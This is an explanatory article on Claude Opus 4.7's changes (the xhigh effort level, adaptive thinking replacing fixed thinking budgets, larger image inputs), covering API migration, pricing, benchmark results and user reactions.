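# New features in Claude Opus 4.7: extra-high effort, file-based memory and higher-resolution vision

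## Claude Opus 4.7 and the terms needed to follow its new features

Claude Opus 4.7 is a large language model (a program that generates text based on patterns in its training data) from the American AI company Anthropic. It came out on 16 April 2026, ten weeks after its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. It accepts text and images and produces text. People use it in Anthropic's apps, through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, or by connecting their software to it directly. Anthropic presented it chiefly as an improvement in software engineering, especially on hard tasks that earlier models needed close supervision to do.

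Anthropic's launch announcement and its guide from the same day, *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), describe five main changes from Opus 4.6. Anthropic added an effort level called xhigh ("extra high"), removed the older of two thinking modes, leaving adaptive thinking, and increased the maximum image size the model can read. It also reported that the model makes better use of notes in files and more often checks its own work before reporting that a task is finished.

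The price is still $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Tokens are the small units of text or image that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Opus 4.7*, also lists a half-price rate for work sent in batches. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the older Opus 4.1 at three times as much, $15 and $75. The cost of a job can change even so, because Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens in a new way.

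At its release, Opus 4.7 was, in Anthropic's words, "less broadly capable" than Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had held back from the public. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that sets out a model's test results and risks, Anthropic explained that a large jump in capabilities had led it to limit access to a few partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to test the safeguards it wanted in place before releasing such systems more widely. Opus 4.7 was the first model to ship with new filters that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic experimented during training with ways to reduce its cybersecurity skills.

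Opus 4.7 scores only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 when the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports 157 for the new model and 156 for its predecessor. Opus 4.7 ranked third among the 176 models that Epoch tracked at the time. A combined score can hide a large gain on one kind of work, so it is a poor guide to any single feature.

When Opus 4.7 was released, users had been complaining for weeks that Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. They included a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. Some suspected Anthropic of saving computing power for Mythos, but Anthropic denied making any changes to benefit other projects. Impressions from that period that Opus 4.7 was a great improvement call for some caution, because users disagreed about how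 well Opus 4.6 was working.

### One coding task from request to report

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a developer's terminal and lets a Claude model work on the files there. Anthropic explains how it operates with the example request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a small job that involves most of the vocabulary needed here. The file auth.ts contains code that, judging by its name, handles an application's logins. The tests are short programs that run this code and check the results against the correct ones.

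The model receives the request as tokens. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, so this request is about nine tokens long. Claude Code sends many more tokens with it, containing standing instructions, called the system prompt, and a description of every tool the model may use.

The model can only write text, so to run the tests it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and specifies what it should do. Here the tool is Bash, which runs commands, and the request contains the command that starts the tests. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it before continuing. In this case, three tests fail.

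On its second turn, the model reads auth.ts and the test file with separate tool calls. On the third, it calls an editing tool to change auth.ts, then calls Bash again to rerun the three tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it writes only text, reporting that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The loop ends because that turn contains no tool call.

The developer typed one line, and the model made five tool calls without further help. This is a short agentic run, a task in which the model makes a series of tool calls with little or no human input. Longer runs, such as reorganising part of a program and updating its tests, can take dozens of calls.

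Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also distinguishes the raw model from the scaffold that manages its context, tools and prompts. The distinction matters when judging Opus 4.7 because either the model or the harness may contribute to a good result, and the same model can do better or worse in a different harness.

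The harness and the model communicate through the Messages API, which developers use to send requests to Claude models. The API normally keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation each time, although a newer option, still in beta, lets the API hold the conversation for a few minutes. If the two files in the example come to 4,000 tokens, the model reads them once, but they are sent as input with both the third and fourth requests. The developer therefore pays for 8,000 tokens, or four cents at the full rate. Input that Anthropic can read back from a cache costs $0.50 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price.

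Everything that accumulates in this way has to fit into the context window, which is the set of tokens a model can take into account at one time. This includes the instructions, tool descriptions, test output, files and the model's own replies. Opus 4.7 has a window of 1 million tokens, roughly 3.5 million characters by the glossary's rule of thumb, and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. Opus 4.6 has a window of the same size. It is unwise to fill the window, because Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. When a conversation nears the limit, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and early instructions can get lost.

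A session is one continuous conversation or run, such as the repair of auth.ts from the first line to the report. The developer can reopen it later with its history intact. A new session starts with a fresh window, according to Anthropic's general account of Claude Code. If the tests fail again next week and the developer opens a new session, the model has no record of what it changed or why unless that information was saved outside the conversation, which is what memory files are for.

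The model may also produce thinking, which is reasoning text that comes before or between its visible outputs. In the example, it might work out why the login code fails before it calls the editing tool. Anthropic bills thinking as output, at the higher of the two rates. Thinking can add to the bill even when the answer is short. In a sample from Anthropic's documentation, made with the later Opus 5.5, the model answered a multiple-choice question with one letter, and the bill was for 32 output tokens. On Opus 4.7, earlier thinking also stays in the conversation by default, so it takes up room in the context window and counts as input in later requests.

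### Settings, limits and behaviours

Each of the five changes would affect the repair of auth.ts at a different point. The developer picks an effort level, which sets how much work the model should put into its responses. Opus 4.7 adds xhigh, a level between high and max that Opus 4.6 did not have. Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides at each step whether to think at all, was already available. Developers could also once give a Claude model a fixed allowance of thinking tokens, but Opus 4.7 does not support this.

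Opus 4.7 accepts images at up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side. If the developer had attached a screenshot of the broken login page, the model could have read it at up to that resolution. The developer would not have had to turn this on, because the change is in the model and adds no API parameter.

Memory and self-verification, the model's checking of its own output, are matters of behaviour. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 is "better at using" files of notes, which implies that earlier models used them too. Earlier models also checked their work. The second run of the tests in the example is self-verification in its simplest form, and Anthropic describes verification as an ordinary phase of work in Claude Code for any Claude model. Axios overstated the change when it reported "a new ability to double-check its own work". Factory, one of the 28 customers Anthropic chose to quote in the announcement,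 described the improvement as "more reliable follow-through on validation steps".

These distinctions determine what counts as evidence. The documentation of the time shows whether xhigh exists, whether a fixed thinking budget still works and how large an image may be, and a single API request can confirm each answer. Behaviours are not listed in any specification, and they vary with the task, the instructions and the effort level. To establish that Opus 4.7 checks its work more often than Opus 4.6, one must give both models the same tasks under the same conditions and count the checks. The effects of settings and limits also need testing. The documentation shows that Opus 4.7 accepts larger images, but only a test can show whether it reads them better, or whether xhigh yields better code than high.

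Such tests are easy to get wrong. Anthropic originally reported that Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. According to a footnote to the launch results, Anthropic then adjusted its harness to bring out more of the model's ability, and the same model scored 73.8. If the two scores had come from different models, the seven-point gain would have looked like progress.

Other behaviors changed at the same time, which makes before-and-after comparisons even harder. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 calls tools less often and reasons more, delegates less to subagents (helpers that each work in their own context window), and fits the length of its answers to the difficulty of the question. It also follows instructions more literally. *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's guide for users of the Claude apps, advises people to reread their standing instructions because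 the model may now take a phrase like "be brief" literally. A team that kept its old prompts could therefore get worse results after moving to Opus 4.7, even though it is a better model, and Anthropic told developers to retune both prompts and harnesses.

### Later models and present status

Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's newest Opus model for six weeks. Anthropic released its direct successor, Opus 4.8, with a system card dated 28 May (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) promised much better performance at the same price as Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was still the latest Opus in early December 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, and its list price of $4 and $20 per million tokens is also lower than that of Opus 4.7. Anthropic has a more expensive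 line above Opus, called Fable, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the newest Fable model as the company's most capable generally available model. By November, Opus 4.7 had fallen to 30th of 240 models on Epoch AI's index, where the leading score was 173.

Developers can still use Opus 4.7. By August, Anthropic had labelled it "Active (legacy)" and was advising users to move to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a legacy model as one that will receive no more updates and may be deprecated later, meaning that Anthropic would set a retirement date and name a replacement. As of early December, the status table on the same page lists Opus 4.7 as "Active". Although the labels differ, both appear beside the same earliest retirement date, 16 April 2027, a year after the model's release. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Requests to a retired model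 fail.

Anthropic rewrites much of its documentation with each release, so readers looking up Opus 4.7 need to check which model a page describes. The page that once introduced Opus 4.7's new features is now *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, which gives medium as the default effort level and states that developers cannot turn thinking off. But Opus 4.7 defaults to high effort on the API, and users can run it without thinking.

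## The extra-high effort level and how the effort setting works

Developers set the effort level in the `output_config.effort` field of the API request. Opus 4.7 accepts five values: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The model receives the value along with the prompt, and the value steers it much as an instruction in the prompt would. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models to behave differently at each level. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it learned in training, are the same at every level.

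The effort level affects every token the model writes. Anthropic's reference page, *Effort*, lists these as text, tool calls with their arguments, and thinking. The setting therefore still matters when thinking is off.

Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so guides that assign each level a fixed number of thinking tokens are wrong. The mistake may come from confusing effort with the older thinking mode, in which developers did set such a number. The model still thinks about hard problems at low effort, though less than at higher levels, and it generally doesn't pad out easy tasks at high effort. Hallie writes that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective.

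The difference in token use between two levels also varies by task. Hallie gives an example prompt that produces about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level. The gap was much smaller in an Anthropic talk, where the presenter asked Opus 4.7 to simulate cars on a one-way street with a traffic light. According to jc-aiwiki's notes, the low-effort run took about 50 seconds and used about 4,600 output tokens, while the high-effort run took about twice as long and used about twice as many tokens. The low-effort version worked, but its traffic light stood in the middle of the road.

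Developers who need a hard limit have to use another field, max_tokens, which cuts a response off in mid-stream when the model reaches it.

### What changes between low and high effort

At lower effort levels, the model tends to make fewer tool calls and to combine several operations into one call. It starts work without an introduction and confirms the result briefly. At higher levels, it may make more calls, explain its plan first, comment its code more fully and finish with a detailed summary.

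To repair auth.ts at low effort, the model might read both files in one call, make one edit, run the three failing tests once and report the result in one line. At xhigh it might also read the code that uses the login functions, run the project's other tests and explain why the bug occurred. Hallie adds that effort affects how far the model gets before it returns to the user. At low effort it is more likely to ask for missing context than to use tokens finding it.

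The model's plans also become broader and deeper at higher effort levels, but it revises them as results come in. If it starts with three possible causes of a bug and the first check finds the cause, it will typically write that the other two checks are no longer needed and move on. A high setting therefore does not require it to do a set amount of work.

This helps users diagnose a bad result. If the model skipped a file or did not run the tests, Hallie recommends raising the effort level. If it had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, a more capable model is the better fix.

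Opus 4.7 follows the effort setting more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium, where it does only what the user asked. This saves tokens but can produce shallow reasoning on complex problems. When that happens, Anthropic recommends raising the effort level rather than working around it in the prompt. Developers who must stay at low effort for speed can tell the model that the task involves several steps and needs careful thought.

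### From three levels to five

Anthropic introduced the effort parameter with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* compares that model with the smaller Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort level, it scored 4.3 points more than Sonnet with 48% fewer tokens. These figures imply that going from medium to the highest level added 4.3 points and slightly more than doubled token use.

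The setting was then a beta feature, and developers had to switch it on with a special header, according to maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026). Its three levels were low, medium and high. Opus 4.6 no longer required the header when it came out in February 2026, and The Tech Outlook listed a fourth level, max, for that model. Documentation from LangChain, a software library for building on language models, confirms that only Opus 4.6 supported max at that point.

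Opus 4.7 introduced xhigh, an effort level for long, difficult work. It is below max, which already existed, and costs less. If someone selects xhigh for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the program runs the model at high instead.

Anthropic's advice for Opus 4.7 comes from the reference page and from the Claude Code guide it published at launch:

| Level | First available with | Anthropic's advice for Opus 4.7 |
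| --- | --- | --- |
| low | Opus 4.5 | Short, tightly scoped tasks; add a checklist if the task has several parts |
| medium | Opus 4.5 | Average work where cost matters |
| high | Opus 4.5 | Advanced work at a moderate cost, or several sessions at once; the minimum for most demanding tasks |
| xhigh | Opus 4.7 | The starting point for coding and agentic runs, and for exploratory work such as detailed web searches |
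| max | Opus 4.6 | The hardest problems, and only if tests show room for improvement above xhigh |

In the launch announcement, Anthropic suggested starting with high or xhigh effort for coding, but its reference page now recommends xhigh. The Claude Code guide lists typical uses for xhigh, including designing interfaces between programs, moving old code to a new system and reviewing large codebases.

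At xhigh and max, developers also need to set a high enough output limit. Anthropic suggests starting with max_tokens at 64,000, half the most Opus 4.7 can write in one response, and adjusting from there. The limit covers thinking as well as visible output, so a low value could cut the model off before it finishes its answer. A response that used all 64,000 tokens would cost $1.60. The limit applies to each request, not to a whole agentic run.

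### Two defaults at launch, and the complaints before it

When Opus 4.7 launched, API requests that left out the effort field ran at high. In Claude Code, Anthropic raised the default to xhigh on all plans. The change applied automatically to existing users, except those who had chosen a level themselves.

Most people who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code therefore changed the model and the effort level at the same time, so they could not tell which change was responsible for any improvement in their results.

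The default had already changed twice that spring, and one of those changes helps explain the complaints about Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high as the default. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks in the company's own tests.

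Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort selector easier to find, but most people stayed at the default, medium. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic found two other causes, unrelated to effort. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier thinking in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in its final reply. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

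The company says none of these problems affected the API. But Claude Code users who compared the two models that spring did so under changing conditions. Those who tried Opus 4.7 in its first four days had a higher effort level than before and a system prompt that made the model worse at coding.

### What tests show about the five levels

Anthropic's main evidence at launch was a chart of the model's score on an internal coding evaluation against the tokens it used at each effort level. From this, Anthropic concluded that token use had improved at every level. In this evaluation the model works alone from a single user prompt, and Anthropic warns that the results may not represent token use in interactive coding.

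Tests with only one user message probably make interactive work look cheaper than it is. In its Claude Code guide, Anthropic explains that Opus 4.7 reasons more after each user message, which improves its work over long sessions but tends to use more tokens. Single-message tests hardly capture this effect. Anthropic recommends measuring the difference on real traffic.

According to Anthropic's guide, Opus 4.7 beats Opus 4.6 at the same effort level, sometimes with fewer tokens. Hex, one of the customers Anthropic chose to quote, made the stronger claim that Opus 4.7 at low effort was roughly equivalent to Opus 4.6 at medium. This is consistent with the guide, but it is one company's impression and came without figures. A lower level is therefore worth trying after upgrading, though it may not be enough.

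Two sets of results cover all five levels. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, as reported in longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Stet's *Opus 4.7 Low Vs Medium Vs High Vs Xhigh Vs Max* (2026) reports an independent test on 29 real programming tasks from GraphQL-go-tools, an open-source library.

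| Level | Humanity's Last Exam | Stet: tasks passed | Stet: passed code review | Stet: cost per task | Stet: time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | 43.0% | 23 of 29 | 5 of 29 | $2.50 | 6.4 min |
| medium | 48.4% | 28 of 29 | 10 of 29 | $3.15 | 7.5 min |
| high | 53.2% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 29 | $5.01 | 11.9 min |
| xhigh | 55.4% | 25 of 29 | 4 of 29 | $6.51 | 13.4 min |
| max | 54.7% | 27 of 29 | 8 of 29 | $8.84 | 16.6 min |

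The gains on the exam shrink as effort rises, from 5.4 points between low and medium to 4.8 between medium and high and 2.2 between high and xhigh. The score falls by 0.7 points from xhigh to max, which is too little to show that the extra work does harm.

In Stet's test, medium did best, and higher levels cost more without improving the results. The new default, xhigh, passed code review on fewer tasks than any other level. But with only 29 tasks, a difference of three or four could easily be due to chance. The rise in cost is clearer because it occurred at every step.

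Another independent test contradicts Stet on medium effort. In duellab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve*, Opus 4.7 did worse at medium than at the lowest and highest of the three settings tested, while Opus 4.6 showed no such dip. The article offers only a speculative explanation. Because Stet found medium the best level and duellab found it the worst, neither test is a safe basis for choosing a level for different work.

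Anthropic says max "shows diminishing returns" and is more prone to overthinking. The exam results support the claim about diminishing returns. Stet's results are less clear. Max did somewhat better than xhigh and cost 36% more, but it did no better than medium, which cost a little over a third as much as max.

Vending-Bench, a long simulation in which the model runs a vending-machine business, provides a counterexample. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Opus 4.7 earned $10,937, but only $7,971 at high effort, which was no better than the $8,018 earned by Opus 4.6. The comparison does not separate xhigh from max, but it shows that effort above high can bring a large gain.

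Task length may explain part of the disagreement. In its general description of xhigh, Anthropic mentions coding and agentic runs that last more than 30 minutes and use millions of tokens. Stet's tasks took 17 minutes or less on average, even at max. If extra effort helps mainly on longer tasks, then both results make sense, but xhigh is an expensive default for the short jobs people also do in Claude Code.

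Some users objected to the default for that reason, including one quoted by thezvi who complained that it doubled token use. In Stet's test, xhigh cost 30% more than high and about twice as much as medium, which had been Claude Code's default until nine days before the launch.

### Changing the level in the middle of a conversation

According to Anthropic's launch guide, Claude Code users can switch levels during a task to manage their token use. The guide does not mention that switching can itself be expensive because of prompt caching.

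Changing the effort level in output_config between requests can force the API to process all or part of the conversation again. The cache stores the beginning of a request in processed form, and the API can reuse it only if the next request begins the same way. The effort level helps shape the prompt the model receives, so after a change the new prompt may not match the stored one.

For a conversation of 200,000 tokens, reading the input from the cache costs 10 cents on Opus 4.7, while processing it again at the normal price costs a dollar. A switch to a lower effort level that requires this reprocessing would have to save 36,000 output tokens to make up the 90-cent difference.

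Anthropic therefore advises developers who rely on the cache to pick a level at the start and keep it. For those who do want to change it, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends waiting until the cache will break anyway, such as when the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Claude Code users can also give a subagent its own effort level, so it can do a simple search at low effort while the main conversation stays at xhigh.

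Starting with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, developers can set a new effort level in a message within the conversation. Everything before that message stays the same, so the cache remains valid. Opus 4.7 does not support this per-message setting, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as a beta feature.

### Effort on later models

Every later model on Anthropic's list of models that support effort also has xhigh, including the small Haiku 5.5. However, Anthropic (2026) set Opus 4.8 to high by default in its late-May Claude Code release notes and suggested xhigh for harder tasks. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the current Claude Code reference, lists Opus 4.7 as the only model that starts at xhigh.

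The lower default did not necessarily mean less work, because Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model, and the same level name can stand for different amounts of effort. Hallie reports that Opus 4.8 at its default level gave better results than Opus 4.7 at its default, for about the same number of tokens. In Claude Code, that means high on Opus 4.8 used roughly as many tokens as xhigh on Opus 4.7.

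Anthropic has also become more cautious about recommending the upper levels. For Fable 5.2, it says high effort already provides most of the capability gain, and it advises developers to use xhigh only where they have measured a benefit.

The default effort level fell to medium with Opus 5.5, on the API and in Claude Code. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matched or beat Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. An API developer who moves from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level goes from high to medium, and a Claude Code user who has never chosen one goes from xhigh to medium.

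## Adaptive thinking and the end of fixed thinking budgets

Opus 4.7 has one thinking mode, adaptive thinking, in which the model decides at each step whether to think and for how long. On the API, thinking is off until a request turns it on, so thezvi's remark that readers were now "forced to use Adaptive Thinking" applies only to people who want the model to think. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, thinking was also off by default on Opus 4.6, and developers can set it to "disabled" on either model.

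The effort level is separate from the thinking setting, so a developer who asks Opus 4.7 for xhigh effort but leaves out the thinking field gets a thorough response with no thinking.

For its launch results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, Anthropic disabled thinking and averaged five attempts per task. The score is therefore not evidence for adaptive thinking. The model can also do well without thinking on some other work. Håvard Ihle, who runs a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, reported that Opus 4.7 with no thinking roughly matched Opus 4.6 at high effort while using a tenth of the tokens.

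### Thinking in the Claude apps and in Claude Code

In the Claude apps, users control thinking with a toggle. On Opus 4.6, leaving it on made the model think about every question, even trivial ones. On Opus 4.7, the same toggle turns on adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to think about each question. Anthropic advised users to leave it on.

With adaptive thinking turned off, Opus 4.7 does not think at all. This confused some people, including one user quoted by thezvi who had expected that turning it off would make the model think all the time.

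Claude Code also uses adaptive thinking with Opus 4.7. On Opus 4.6, users can still go back to a fixed budget by turning off adaptive thinking with the environment variable CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING and setting the budget with another, MAX_THINKING_TOKENS. According to NUILab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits*, neither variable has any effect on Opus 4.7.

### An easy lookup and a hard bug in both modes

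In the older mode, extended thinking, the developer sets a token budget in the budget_tokens field. The budget must be at least 1,024 tokens and normally lower than max_tokens, the limit on the whole response. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* recommends starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones. The budget is a target, and the model may use far fewer tokens.

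Suppose a developer sends two requests to Opus 4.6 with a budget of 16,000 tokens. In the first, the developer asks which file sets how long a login lasts. In the second, the developer asks the model to find and fix a bug that logs some users out at random.

For the lookup, the model thinks, searches the project and names the file. The thinking is probably short because there is little to work out, but the developer still waits and pays for it.

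With a fixed thinking budget, Opus 4.6 cannot think between tool calls. While working on the bug, it therefore thinks only at the start, when it has seen little more than the developer's description. It then reads files, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test disproves its theory, it has to choose the next step without thinking again.

The developer could give the lookup a smaller budget than the bug. But changing the budget within a conversation breaks the prompt cache, as changing the effort level can. In a demonstration with Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic raised the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on the third request. The API then had to store 1,370 tokens again instead of reading them from the cache.

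With adaptive thinking on, Opus 4.7 can call the search tool immediately for the lookup and answer from the result. For the bug, it might think briefly about where to look, open several files without thinking, and then think at length when a test contradicts its theory. The developer changes no settings between the two requests, so the cache stays valid.

Interleaved thinking is thinking between tool calls. Developers could turn it on for Opus 4.5 with a special header, Opus 4.6 has it in adaptive mode, and on Opus 4.7 it comes automatically with adaptive thinking. It matters most in long agentic runs, where much of the useful information arrives in tool results after the work has begun.

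How often the model skips thinking depends partly on the effort level. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* documentation for Amazon Bedrock states that Claude almost always thinks at high effort and may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. But Anthropic told Claude Code users, whose default was xhigh, that the model can skip thinking when a step does not benefit from it. Both descriptions could be right if the model nearly always thinks at some point in a demanding request but not at every step.

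### What developers had to change

The part of the old request that matters here looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-6",
  "max_tokens": 48000,
  "thinking": {"type": "enabled", "budget_tokens": 16000}
}
```

If the developer changes only the model name to claude-opus-4-7, the request fails. The API returns error 400, the standard web code for a request that the server cannot accept. The message begins `"thinking.type.enabled" is not supported for this model` and directs the developer to adaptive thinking and the effort setting. This request works:

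```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-7",
  "max_tokens": 48000,
  "thinking": {"type": "adaptive"},
  "output_config": {"effort": "high"}
}
```

The effort line is optional because the API defaults to high, but the thinking line is needed to turn thinking on. If a developer fixes the error by deleting the whole thinking field, the request will work, but the model will respond without thinking.

Anthropic deprecated fixed budgets with Opus 4.6, which still accepts them, and announced that a later model would drop them. The *Model Migration Guide*, a set of instructions for coding agents that update software to new Claude models, warns that no effort level corresponds exactly to a given budget, because effort affects more than thinking. A team moving from a 16,000-token budget therefore has to test to find a suitable effort level.

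Opus 4.7 also stopped accepting the sampling parameters temperature, top_p and top_k. A request that includes any of them returns a 400 error, even if it does not use thinking. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one. Temperature sets how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, while top_p and top_k exclude unlikely ones.

Many developers set temperature to 0 because they wanted the same answer every time. The *Model Migration Guide* notes that this never guaranteed identical outputs, and suggests low effort and a tighter prompt instead. It recommends that developers who raised the temperature to get variety ask for it in the prompt. A web designer, for example, could have the model propose four visual directions before building one. That may produce more useful variety than random sampling, but it does not replace a numerical setting for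 researchers who want to vary only the randomness.

Developers who reach Opus 4.7 through an intermediary may not see these errors. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, accepts the sampling parameters and its own token limit for reasoning but ignores them. A request with an old budget therefore succeeds, and the developer may wrongly assume that the budget still applies. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its `reasoning.effort` setting on Claude models, so developers had to set the effort level through `verbosity` instead.

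### Thinking that the developer cannot see

Opus 4.6 returned a summary of its thinking by default. On Opus 4.7, the response still contains a thinking block, but its text is empty unless the developer adds `"display": "summarized"` to the thinking settings. The change causes no error, so it is easy to miss. In a product that shows the model's reasoning as it works, users will see what looks like a long pause before the answer if the developer keeps the new default.

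The block also contains a signature, a string that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. Developers should send the block back unchanged with the next request, even when its text is empty, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic charges developers for all the thinking the model produces, even if they receive only a summary or no thinking text, according to its *自适应思考*, a Chinese-language page on adaptive thinking from the Opus 4.6 period. A separate model writes the summaries at no charge.

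An empty thinking block therefore means that the model thought and the API left out the text. If there is no block, the model usually treated the request as simple enough to answer directly. The block is also missing when the developer forces the model to call a tool, because the response then starts with the call. These are the first causes to check when Opus 4.7 seems to be skipping its reasoning.

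### Evidence that adaptive thinking performs better

Anthropic's main argument for adaptive thinking is that the model uses tokens where they help. Over a long agentic run, skipping the thinking on steps that don't need it can save a good deal of time. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 was "less prone to overthinking" than its predecessor, but gave no measurements.

Anthropic's *Model Migration Guide* makes a stronger claim, that adaptive thinking outperforms fixed budgets "on internal evaluations", but it doesn't name the evaluations or give scores. AWS also says that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance". Anthropic's page from the Opus 4.6 period has nearly the same wording, so the AWS statement isn't independent confirmation.

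These claims date from Opus 4.6, which offers both adaptive thinking and fixed budgets. Researchers can't compare the two directly on Opus 4.7 because the API rejects fixed budgets. An outside researcher could run the same tasks in both modes on Opus 4.6, but the result might not hold for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic says handles adaptive thinking better.

However, Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, OpenAI's MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find a particular passage among many similar ones in a long conversation. At 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.7 scored 59.2%, compared with 91.9% for Opus 4.6. thezvi understood that Opus 4.6 had reached its score with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support.

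If that is right, some tasks benefit from more thinking than Opus 4.7 does on its own. But the two models also differ in training, so removing the fixed thinking budget may explain only part of the drop.

A small test by the journalist Kelsey Piper avoids that problem because it involves only Opus 4.7. Piper gave the model 1,000 words of her unpublished fiction and asked who had written them. Through the API, with thinking at its maximum, it named her in all five attempts. In the chat app it was unreliable and sometimes got the answer only after she pushed it to think more. The test covers one text and a handful of attempts, and the app may differ from the API in other ways, such as its system prompt. Still, the results suggest that the model could identify her but sometimes allocated too little thinking to do so.

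### Complaints about skipped reasoning

Piper's experience was common in the days after the launch. The biggest negative reaction thezvi found among users was opposition to adaptive thinking on non-coding tasks. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported that the model regularly treated anything other than mathematics or code as low effort. He wrote that it rarely used thinking for analysis, writing or research, and so did not search the web or use other tools. He often got worse answers than from Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

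Opus 4.7 tends to call fewer tools than Opus 4.6, which helps explain why the two problems appeared together. The model can answer a question it rates as easy from memory, without reasoning or searching. Anthropic advised app users to name the source they want, such as the web or a shared drive.

The technology executive Mikhail Parakhin found Opus 4.7 "dramatically better" at coding but said he had to fight adaptive thinking on other tasks. The philosopher Seth Lazar wanted maximum thinking every time. He gave the example of a complex conversation about immigration status, in which the model might treat the answer as settled halfway through. Piper said she would keep using Opus 4.6 by default.

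These are anecdotes, and annoyed users are more likely to post than satisfied ones. At least one user quoted by thezvi thought adaptive thinking worked "pretty decently". But several people independently described the same fault, and Anthropic partly accepted the criticism.

Sean Strong, the product manager for the Claude.ai chat app, replied to Mollick that Anthropic had trained the model itself to decide when to think, an approach it had already used with Sonnet 4.6. He said the feature was not a router, a separate system that sorts questions into easy and hard ones. Strong acknowledged that the tuning in the app was not perfect yet, said his team was working on it, and asked for examples of questions where the model should have thought but did not.

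The distinction between a router and a trained model matters less to users than to engineers, because both can misclassify a hard question as easy. Mollick's main objection was that the app had no manual override like ChatGPT's.

Some users soon noticed an improvement. One called the launch version "a major regression" that Anthropic had since fixed, while another said the model had improved but was still too reluctant to think after three or four turns. A third guessed that Anthropic had initially run the app at low effort and later raised it. It is unclear what Anthropic changed. Unrelated bugs in those first days may also have caused some of the early complaints.

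The API and Claude Code offered more ways to correct shallow reasoning than the app did. The main one was a higher effort level, which Anthropic usually recommends for this problem. Users can also ask for more thought in the prompt, for instance by saying that the problem "is harder than it looks". Telling the model to answer directly when in doubt saves tokens but may reduce accuracy somewhat on harder steps. The *Model Migration Guide* recommends this when a long or complicated system prompt makes the model think too often.

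App users later got more control. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* now lists Opus 4.7 among the models with an effort selector, which is separate from the thinking toggle. Someone like Lazar can set effort to max and turn thinking on. This makes the model less likely to skip reasoning, but the user still can't decide how long it thinks.

### Less control over cost and response time

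Businesses that ran the same kind of request thousands of times had another reason to prefer fixed budgets, which helped them estimate how long a response would take and what it would cost. Anthropic writes in *Extended thinking* that the older mode "remains useful" for work that needs predictable response times or precise control of thinking costs, but Opus 4.7 does not offer it.

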